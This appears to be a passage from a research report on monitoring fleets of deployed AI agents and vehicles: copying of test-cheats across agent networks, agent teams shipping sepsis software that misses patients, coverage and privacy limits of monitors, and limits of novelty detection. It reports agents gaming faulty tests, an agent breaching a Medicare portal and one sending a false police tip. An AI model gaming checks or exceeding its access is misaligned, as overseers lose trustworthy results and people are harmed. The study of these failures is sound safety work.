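The 44 percent in the top row is much higher than the 7 percent for agents working alone. The difference seems to come from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, rather than from teamwork itself. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. A developer who tests an agent alone with slightly different instructions could therefore badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

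Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the others cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Some of this gap, too, could come from differences between problems.

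Spotting a cheat does not necessarily stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated as well. Warnings helped more than rejection did. When the honest agents in a network posted that the test was faulty, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without the warnings. Warnings worked less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, but 82 percent did if it was already marked as accepted.

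The danger depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the next, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. Every task had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

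A monitor that recognises cheating could flag each of these agents separately, while one that only counts passed tests would rate the cheats as successes. Neither would show that one agent had learned the trick from another. Developers may not know which agents can influence each other. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that this communication helped unwanted behaviour to spread, though it is unclear how much.

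### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can do harm without any copying if each agent does its own part and nobody checks the result. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*.

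In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the result on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how agents balanced safety against cost.

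Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine agents in a team ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

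In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so the gap did not simply grow with the model's ability. A developer therefore could not predict a team's behaviour from testing the single model, or even from the same team's behaviour on a different task.

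Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent in a group ignores a problem it would have dealt with if working alone. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete software on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they discovered it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points.

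This adjustment does not prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A Claude model identified them in the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Changes to the teams provide more direct evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole product, with authority to change any file, the sepsis score rose by an average of 26 points. When the team also had a written safety specification, the average rise was 32 points. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

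A monitor that checks whether each agent did what the manager asked could give all eight coders a good score while the finished software sends sepsis patients home. To catch this failure, the monitor would also have to test the finished software, or at least record whether any agent had.

### What a fleet monitor should measure

The robotaxi and agent cases suggest measuring four things: the load on shared resources, whether systems act at the same time, the links between systems, and spread along those links. No known monitor has tested all four together, so the following design is an inference.

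The load on a resource is the demand for it divided by its capacity. In the queue example the load was 1,500/1,200, or 1.25, and a queue keeps growing as long as the load stays above 1. The developer should track the load and queue length for every resource that many systems use, such as remote helpers, charging points or a database. It is hard to know which resources to include. An engineer who listed helpers and charging points might forget that stopped cars also use up road space.

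Simultaneity is the number of systems that do the same thing at the same time. Suppose again that each of 1,000 cars calls a helper in 1 percent of minutes. If the cars are independent, calls per minute average 10, with a variance of 9.9. If they all call in the same minutes, the average is still 10 but the variance is 9,900. A ratio of variance to average far above 1 indicates that the systems are acting together. Rush hour also raises the ratio, so the developer should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

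Links are the routes by which one system can affect another. For agents, they include shared files and memory, messages, and access to each other's code. The developer should map these links from observed traffic as well as from the design, since agents may find routes that nobody intended.

With such a map, the developer can test whether a behaviour is spreading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have started to use a strange command, and each agent has six neighbours. If the 50 were scattered at random, about 13 of them would have a neighbour that also uses the command, with a standard deviation of about 4. If 40 of them do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. In a real, irregular network, the developer can use a permutation test, keeping the links fixed, shuffling the behaviour among the agents many times, and recounting after each shuffle.

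This does not rule out a shared environment, because linked agents often work on similar tasks and may have found the same command independently. Shuffling only among agents with similar tasks would partly correct for that. The developer should also check whether an agent started using the command after its neighbour did and had read the neighbour's work. The strongest test is an experiment like Vaid's, in which a researcher randomly chooses which agents see the behaviour.

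### Ordinary failures of capacity and coordination

An engineer might object that these are ordinary failures under a new name. The San Francisco backlog was a shortage of capacity, and agents that leave a fault for someone else to fix are badly coordinated. Engineers have studied queues for over a century, and a simulation with enough cars and unpowered traffic lights could have exposed the problem. Smith calls the road conditions during the power cut unusual but foreseeable, and he and Matt Wansley had previously called for emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

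The objection is largely right about the power cut, but a familiar mechanism can still produce a regime that is not on the developer's list. Waymo had a rule for dark traffic signals and experience with smaller outages, yet the backlog still caused delays. Even when an operator knows that queues exist, someone has to measure the load on the whole fleet to find out which queue will overflow and when.

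The familiar remedies are also less dependable for AI agents. More computing power would not stop agents from copying a cheat, and the group chats and reviews that Srinivasan and colleagues tried are standard ways to coordinate a team. Calling the problem in the sepsis task a "coordination failure" may be accurate, but that description would not have led a developer straight to the remedy that worked.

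The objection does help decide how broadly to define the new class. If Waymo recorded the December regime as "power cut", an earthquake that overwhelmed its staff would count as new, whereas defining the regime as "more requests than staff can answer" would place the earthquake in a known class, and the same response might work. Reducing the cars' dependence on remote help would cover even more cases. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Wuhan stoppage, describes a draft national standard that would require cars to handle the situation themselves when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

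Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. The queue example supports this, because a fleet that handled an outage well with 700 cars could still fail with 1,000, even if each car behaved as before.

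## Which systems and data a fleet monitor can see

Coverage is the share of deployed systems and activity that a monitor can see. It limits every method, because no statistic can detect a regime that exists only in data the monitor never receives. The methods described so far mostly assume that the developer receives data from the whole fleet, but some customers forbid the developer to keep their data, some run the model through another company's cloud, and some might agree to send a daily score but no records.

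When the regime raised the daily scores of 500 out of 10,000 offices by half a standard deviation, the sum of the scores from all the offices took four days to rise by five standard deviations. The same calculation gives very different results with data from only some of the offices.

| Offices the developer can see | Affected offices in view | Days to five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 4 |
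| A random quarter | 125 | 16 |
| Three quarters, but 90% of the affected offices are in the rest | 50 | 300 |
| Three quarters, and all the affected offices are in the rest | 0 | Never |

The developer in the third row sees three times as many offices as the one in the second row, but needs almost 19 times as long. This kind of concentration is plausible because banks and hospitals are probably more likely than hobbyists to forbid data retention, and they also use agents for different work. A developer who reports that no new regime has appeared should therefore say how many customers the monitor leaves out and what kinds they are.

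### Who sees what

No one organisation sees everything. The table is a simplification, because contracts differ.

| | Usually sees | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts and replies on its own service | What users did with the replies; traffic through other companies' clouds |
| Cloud provider | Load, errors and network traffic of many customers | What the traffic means, if contracts or encryption keep it private |
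| Customer | Full logs of its own agents, and the outcomes | Every other customer |
| Regulator | Reports that companies send, and answers to its questions | Routine operation |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects complaints about these gaps from three workshops and 87 papers. According to one of those papers, developers do not know how people use their models unless a customer monitors that use and passes the information on. Customers can miss some use too, since employees may ask a chatbot work questions through a personal account.

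Anthropic has described what its clustering tool, Clio, leaves out. The 2024 study of how people use Claude covered only the free and Pro versions of the chatbot. It excluded business customers, including those on Team and Enterprise plans and all users of the API, the interface that other software uses to call the model. A fleet of coding agents in offices would mostly fall into these excluded groups. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on part of the API traffic that came directly to Anthropic, but they excluded some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep the conversations. Clio also does not support analysis by geography, so it could not compare cities to find a regional regime such as wildfire smoke.

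Even counting systems can be hard. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents per person. If one person changed a prompt shared by 80 agents and they all started behaving strangely, a monitor might record a new regime in 80 separate systems.

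### Minimum cluster sizes

In the usage study, Clio discards every cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The rule protects people whom a narrow description could identify. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

But a minimum cluster size also hides a new class of shift at first, because the shift starts small. Suppose smoke sends a total of six patients a month to three of the 200 hospitals, and the monitor reports only clusters of at least 25 cases. The developer will learn of the smoke after just over four months if the buffer keeps old cases, and never if it deletes them after 30 days. Even if the buffer keeps old cases, the delay grows to more than a year if only one of the three hospitals shares its data. If the monitor also required cases from ten hospitals, it would not report the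 regime until it had spread to seven more. Sampling adds to the delay, because if the developer analyses one conversation in 100, a cluster of 25 in the sample represents about 2,500 in the fleet.

Anthropic's safety investigations ignore the minimum sizes and skip the step that deletes clusters containing private information. Staff can trace the results to individual accounts, so privacy depends on access controls that limit the results to a small number of authorised people. These investigations avoid the delay inside the company, but a customer, researcher or regulator who receives only the published clusters still faces it.

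Developers have reason to be careful about what they publish. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, but they appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings.

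Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and ran a program that deleted anything resembling an address or phone number, and nothing leaked. But the program also searched for strings shaped like the planted ones, which made zero leaks much easier to achieve, and Mehta did not test the size threshold and the program separately. Summaries that quote users are also easy to attack. Clio's summaries are safer in principle, because a language model writes them with instructions to omit private details. In Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information.

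The defences reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Judging by the planted strings, the 22 missing clusters held only about 7 percent of the conversations, or roughly ten each. Their loss would matter little to someone studying a chatbot's main uses, but more to someone looking for a new class, because they make up 41 percent of the clusters and are the small ones in which a new class is most likely to begin.

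### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on a language model following instructions, and a future model might follow them less well. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, replaced them with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let M be the program that writes the report. For every possible set of reports E,

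Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one conversation can hardly change the chance of any particular report. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Urania works like this:

1. It converts each conversation to an embedding, using a summary as Clio does.
2. It finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
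3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
5. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations.

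Steps 2, 3 and 4 each use up some privacy, and the total ε is the sum of the three amounts.

The guarantee limits detection of small classes. Changing m conversations can multiply the probability of a report by at most about e^(mε). If noise alone would produce a report of a smoke cluster once in 1,000 runs and ε = 1, three real smoke conversations can raise that probability to at most about 2 percent, and six to at most about 40 percent. This limit follows from the definition of the guarantee, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. To improve detection, the developer can accept a larger ε, more false reports or a longer wait for cases.

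If the fixed keyword list has no word for smoke, the description may mention only coughs and breathing, and a reader will probably think of flu. Liu and colleagues propose a version that adds new words from private conversations, but a word must be common enough to pass another noisy test. Noise can also push an empty cluster over the size threshold. Urania then gives it random keywords, so a report can include a class that does not exist.

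Liu and colleagues measured how much Urania's formal privacy guarantee reduced the quality of its summaries by comparing them with summaries of the same conversations from a simplified Clio that had no such guarantee. They conclude that Urania can still extract meaningful insights. The comparison is better suited to common topics than to new classes. The simplified Clio's clusters averaged about 150 conversations, so it could easily have merged a class of six conversations into a larger cluster. If Urania had missed that class too, the comparison would not have shown a loss.

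### Flags, scores and models

Hospitals can also share less than a description. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulates several clinical centres that use the same model, each with its own drift monitor. At any time, each monitor outputs 1 if it has detected drift and 0 otherwise, and the outputs from all the centres together indicate how severe the drift is.

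A yes-or-no flag can carry much of the information in a full score, depending on its threshold. Suppose each of the 500 affected offices in the example reports only whether its daily score is above its usual median. About 96 more offices than usual will report yes each day, which is 1.9 standard deviations. The evidence reaches five standard deviations in seven days, compared with four days for full scores. If each office instead reports only scores above 4, reaching the same level takes more than two years. High thresholds suit the staff who have to answer local alarms, but a fleet monitor should request a second, more sensitive flag.

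Sites can also share models. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called FedDrift. Each site tests the existing shared models on its newest labelled data. If even the best model has become clearly worse, the site starts a new one. The server merges two models when each does nearly as well on the other's data, so sites with the same change end up sharing a model even if the change reached them at different times. FedDrift needs labels because it measures errors, but this also lets it detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the new guideline on blood clots.

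The next table compares the options. Its comparisons are inferred from how the methods work, because no study has tested them all on one fleet.

| What leaves the site | Faint change in many systems | Small new class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | Yes, if the threshold is low | No |
| Daily score | Yes | No |
| Trained model | Yes, if it affects accuracy and labels arrive | Groups systems, but does not describe the cases |
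| Averages of local clusters | Sometimes | Only if each site has several cases |
| Embeddings of single unexplained cases | Sometimes | Yes, with less privacy |
| Differentially private summary | For common topics | Not with only a few cases |

### Is split monitoring already hiding fleet-wide patterns?

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a company with 45 customer-service agents whose feedback sits in separate databases. Customers who ask for refunds are unhappy 12, 15 and 18 percent of the time with three of the agents, when 5 percent is normal. Each agent's team makes its own small fix. Only the combined data show that the problems have a common cause: the system passes customers from agent to agent before anyone can refund them.

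This is a constructed example. The three researchers call the combined analysis hypothetical, and they compiled their list of threats by prompting a generative model and having an expert check the results. The example also shows less than it seems to. Every agent's figure is at least twice the normal level, so local monitors would detect the problem but not its cause.

Another of their scenarios is more convincing because simple arithmetic confirms that it is possible. In it, every agent treats two groups of applicants almost equally, but the company as a whole does not. Suppose one agent approves 80 percent of loan applications and another approves 50 percent, whoever applies, so neither agent's log contains a gap between men and women. If the first agent handles 70 percent of men's applications but only 40 percent of women's, and the second handles the rest, the company approves 71 percent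 of men and 62 percent of women.

Real cases show more convincingly than either scenario that split monitoring can hide a pattern, though they don't show how often this happens. Clio found the spam network only by comparing accounts, and the developers whose models had attacked real websites during Irregular's tests each saw only their own runs.

When the agents belong to different organisations, it is also unclear who would combine the data. The operator of a shared platform could do it, but Reid and colleagues point out that no platform sits between participants on the open internet, and that methods for pooling data from volunteers or detecting patterns from a partial view are at an early stage.

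### Legal duties to monitor and report

The law can give regulators, and sometimes developers, information they would otherwise miss. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal some collective regimes. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

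The duties in Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect until December 2027. They are in Chapter IX of the Act, so on paper they already apply, because the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, according to ComplexDiscovery. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which the Digital Omnibus postponed, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. This set of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The postponed sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery.

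Regulators can also question developers about an incident, but only once they have heard that it happened. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The United States has a narrower but older scheme for vehicles. Since 2021, a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. A 2025 amendment set a five-day deadline for reporting the most serious ones. The order improves coverage by putting many companies' crashes into one public dataset, but it leaves out events without a crash, such as a robotaxi waiting at a dark junction for a remote helper. It also lets companies keep some details from the public, including the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design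 domain. Outside analysts would need those details to recognise a new regime.

NIST has not yet supplied a method for AI systems in general. The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues catalogues problems and records repeated calls for guidance on matters such as incident monitoring. One of its sources notes that there is no central body to receive reports, and another that each public incident database uses its own criteria.

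### Two late reports

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the case. The police received the tip, which was marked as spam, and criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the incident.

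Each developer presumably had its own agent's logs from the first day, so poor access to data probably does not explain either delay. The police had the rest of the record, but a false tip alone would have given them little reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it. A monitor can therefore have access to the relevant records while nobody examines them or connects them with what the other party knows.

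A reporting deadline would shorten only part of such a delay. The 15-day deadline in Article 73 starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice a failure can still report it on time. If a fleet like the coding agents in 5,000 offices produces ten failures of a new kind each day, another 600 will occur during those two months.

### How much to pool

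The security tests provide the best argument for wider pooling. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI described its own accident, and a routine exchange between developers might have prompted that search months earlier.

The objections to sharing logs are also serious. Logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may block sharing too, as Rao and colleagues report. Removing names does not always make logs anonymous, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who was using it. Mehta adds that people may stop asking chatbots about mental illness or domestic violence if they fear their questions will appear in a published analysis.

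Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that usage data can also reveal a developer's customer base to competitors, which discourages companies from publishing it even when publication would serve the public. A central store of prompts from thousands of organisations would attract thieves and give its operator a powerful means of surveillance.

Most of these objections apply much more to text and detailed logs than to scores. An office's daily score reveals very little about any person, yet every statistic that detects a faint change across many systems can be computed from such scores. A developer could collect scores from nearly everyone and request unexplained cases only from systems that an alarm has flagged. This would miss a class of cases too small to change the scores, such as two smoke patients in a hospital, unless sites also routinely shared a few unexplained cases.

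Partial coverage is also useful. In the third row of the first table, the developer needed 300 days because 450 of the 500 affected offices were among the 2,500 it could not see. If 100 of those 2,500 offices agreed to send scores, about 18 of them would be affected, and the sum of the 100 offices' scores alone would reach five standard deviations in 31 days. This assumes that the offices that agree resemble those that refuse, so the developer should choose offices at random and ask each one to take part. An open call would probably attract the offices with the least to hide.

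## Testing a detector against what nobody has seen

A developer who can see most of a fleet still has to test whether the detector works. If the detector found three new regimes last year, it may have found all of them or only three of thirty. The usual measure is recall, the share of real cases that a detector finds, which requires a complete list of those cases. No such list can exist for regimes that nobody has recorded, so developers have to test on substitutes. The choice of substitute matters a great deal because every detector misses some kinds of novelty.

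### Why no detector works against everything

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that any detector that judges one case at a time will do no better than random guessing on some kind of new data, even if it uses a perfect description of normal data.

The difficulty is that many different cases can share the same score, as in Jaziri and colleagues' result on single scores. Suppose a hospital's detector gives a broken wrist and an asthma attack the same score, and patients with that score are normally half wrists and half asthma. If a new regime replaces all the wrists with asthma attacks, the distribution of scores stays the same, and if the detector flagged 5 percent of patients last month, it will still flag 5 percent now.

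The proof covers only single cases. A fleet monitor that compares whole collections of records could detect that the broken wrists have disappeared. But if hospitals send the developer only these scores, the pooled data contain no trace of the change, so none of the methods for combining scores can detect it.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no method that learns from normal data alone can get close to the lowest possible error rate for every possible combination of normal and new data. One obstacle is that normal and new data can overlap. Suppose 20 percent of ordinary patients breathe fast, and so does everyone affected by wildfire smoke. If breathing rate is the only measurement, the detector has to give all fast-breathing patients the same label, either normal or new.

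| Share of smoke patients | Errors if fast breathing counts as normal | Errors if it counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

The better choice changes when smoke patients make up one in six of the total. Records from before the smoke can't show what that share will be, so no rule learned from them can be best in both rows.

Detection can be impossible even when normal and new cases do not overlap. Any finite set of training data leaves gaps, and nothing in the data shows whether a gap belongs to rare normal cases or to new ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so ranking cases by unfamiliarity instead of setting a threshold does not avoid the problem.

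Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although their first results were even more discouraging. They disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper about when detection is possible. They also showed that, assuming only that normal and new cases never coincide, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of new cases. If α is 10 percent, that limit is 9 percent, while a detector that calls everything normal is wrong 10 percent of the time.

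Detection is possible if new cases always lie more than a known distance from normal ones. The detector can draw a ball of that radius around every training case and flag whatever falls outside all the balls. It never misses a new case, and false alarms become rarer as more training data fill the gaps. How much data it needs to keep false alarms rare depends on how widely the normal cases are spread. Without a known limit on that spread, no number of training cases fixed in advance is enough.

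Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A developer should therefore state what kind of novelty a test result covers, for example "a rise of half a standard deviation in at least 5 percent of offices". Even such a statement fits awkwardly with traditional safety assurance, because Hodge and colleagues point out that it requires most safety knowledge in advance.

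### Four substitutes for the unknown

Developers can test a detector by hiding a known class from it, planting an artificial regime, replaying a past event, or measuring how much a reviewer has to read. The comparison below is an inference from how the tests work.

| Test | Is the regime real? | Does the tester know its start and size? | What the test measures best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a known class | Yes | Roughly | Recall on recorded classes |
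| Plant a synthetic regime | No | Exactly | Delay, and the smallest change the detector finds |
| Replay a past event | Yes | Roughly | Lead over the people who noticed it |
| Count cases read | Either | Not necessarily | Reviewers' effort |

Engineers can test a detector by hiding a known class from it. For example, they delete flu season from the baseline and the list of known classes, run the detector on data from a winter, and check whether it reports something new. They can repeat this for every class on the list. The main weakness is that the list contains only regimes somebody noticed. Suppose there have been 100 obvious regimes and 100 subtle ones, and people recorded 90 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. A detector that finds every obvious regime and no subtle one would find 90 percent of the recorded regimes but only 10 percent of the unrecorded ones, which are the reason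 for having the detector.

Knowledge of a hidden class can also influence the detector's design. If engineers record temperature because they know about flu, deleting flu from the list does not remove that advantage. They also should not tune the detector on the same class they use to test it. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) introduced a more realistic test for image detectors and found that existing methods quickly approached random guessing as the images became more realistic. Testing on only a few hidden classes also makes the recall estimate imprecise. A detector that finds seven of eight has a recall of 88 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 47 to nearly 100 percent.

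Planting gives the tester much more control. An engineer can take real records from 20 hospitals, raise every breathing rate by half a standard deviation from 1 March, and measure how long the detector takes to respond. Repeating the test with smaller rises shows which are too small to detect. But the editing can leave traces that a real regime would not. If the software rounds the altered values to whole numbers, the detector may respond to the rounding. To check for this, the engineer can run other records through the same software without raising the values. Any extra alarms must then come from the editing.

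Generated images have a similar problem. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports that its image generator sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic picture. The researchers could not prevent this, and kept the noise in the test because it clearly wasn't normal data. That is reasonable, but a detector that catches noise may still miss a realistic picture of something new. Planted regimes are also limited to those somebody has already thought of.

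A replay of a real event avoids that last problem because the event surprised people at the time. Engineers could feed hospital records from 2019 and 2020 to the detector in date order and compare its first alarm with the date on which staff recognised the trouble. The danger is that hindsight influences how the tester sets up the detector. The detector that Subasri and colleagues tested in Toronto found a shift with a 14-day window but not over the whole pandemic, and a tester who already knows about April 2020 could choose the window that works.

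A language model can introduce hindsight into a replay by accident. A model trained in 2026 has learned about COVID-19, so it may use knowledge that no one had in February 2020 to group notes from that month that mention a cough and a lost sense of smell. A fair replay needs a model whose training data end before the event. The engineers should also run the same settings through several uneventful years, because replaying one famous event can't establish a false-alarm rate.

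The reading count comes from Zhong and colleagues, who used it to evaluate Hodoscope instead of precision or recall because the tool only suggests what a person should read. They located the first confirmed problem using a strict rule that looked for clear signs, such as an edited test file. A subtler problem earlier in the order would not have counted, so the measure can understate the tool's performance.

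In another respect, the count understates the reviewer's work, because it covers only the group that contained the problem. Suppose the first bad case is third in one hospital's list. The count is three, but a reviewer who doesn't know which of 200 hospitals to check, and reads one case from each in turn, will need to read between 401 and 600 cases to reach it. The count also stops at the first problem, so a tool that keeps finding the same fault scores as well as one that finds ten different faults. If there is no problem to find, the count never ends, and a reviewer who has read 500 harmless cases can't tell from it whether to read another 500.

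### The Good–Turing estimate

None of these tests estimates how much unseen material remains. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, does so under certain conditions. If n cases have been sorted into types, and n₁ of those types have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next case belongs to an unseen type is about

n₁ / n.

The reasoning resembles the test with hidden classes. Removing a case from the records makes its type unseen only if that type occurred once. Removing each of the n cases in turn therefore produces an unseen type n₁ times, where n₁ is the number of types that occurred once.

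Suppose a developer has sorted a million conversations into types, and 40 of those types have occurred only once. The estimated share of new conversations that belong to types absent from the records is 40/1,000,000, or 0.00004. At ten million conversations a day, that is about 400 a day, with a margin of at least 120 either way from chance alone. Those 400 could belong to 400 different types or to a few that recur, and the formula doesn't show whether any of them is harmful.

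The estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and a new regime violates that assumption. If the million conversations date from the summer, and in September a new kind of fraud begins to make up 0.1 percent of traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day, the summer records will still give an estimate of 400. No formula could produce a better estimate from those records, because the fraud did not exist when they were collected.

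The failure can still be useful, because a developer who expects 400 unfamiliar conversations a day and finds 10,400 has good evidence that something has changed. The Good–Turing estimate is then a baseline for the rate of unexplained cases, and a CUSUM can monitor the difference between the observed rate and that baseline.

Another difficulty is that the answer depends on how finely the developer sorts the cases. The figures below are invented, except for the two extremes, which follow from the formula.

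| How the developer sorts a million cases | Types seen once | Estimated unseen-type cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| One large type | 0 | 0 |
| Broad types | 40 | 400 |
| Narrow types | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Every case its own type | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The developer should calculate the estimate at several levels of detail and report every result. Some ordinary data processing makes the estimate meaningless. A tool that deletes small clusters to protect privacy removes the types seen once, which brings the estimate to zero. The estimate also falls to zero if a faulty interface sends every record twice, because then no type occurs only once.

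### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear only when a model handles far more prompts than its developer tested. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone repeats the request often enough. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, these probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

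The method gives each prompt the score −log(−log p) and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If the points lie near a straight line, extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts. On such a line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

| Number of prompts | Exponent of p for the riskiest prompt | p | Source |
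|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

For the main experiments, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to elicit instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

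The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were better for questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, where the forecast probability differed from the true one by 0.05 on average.

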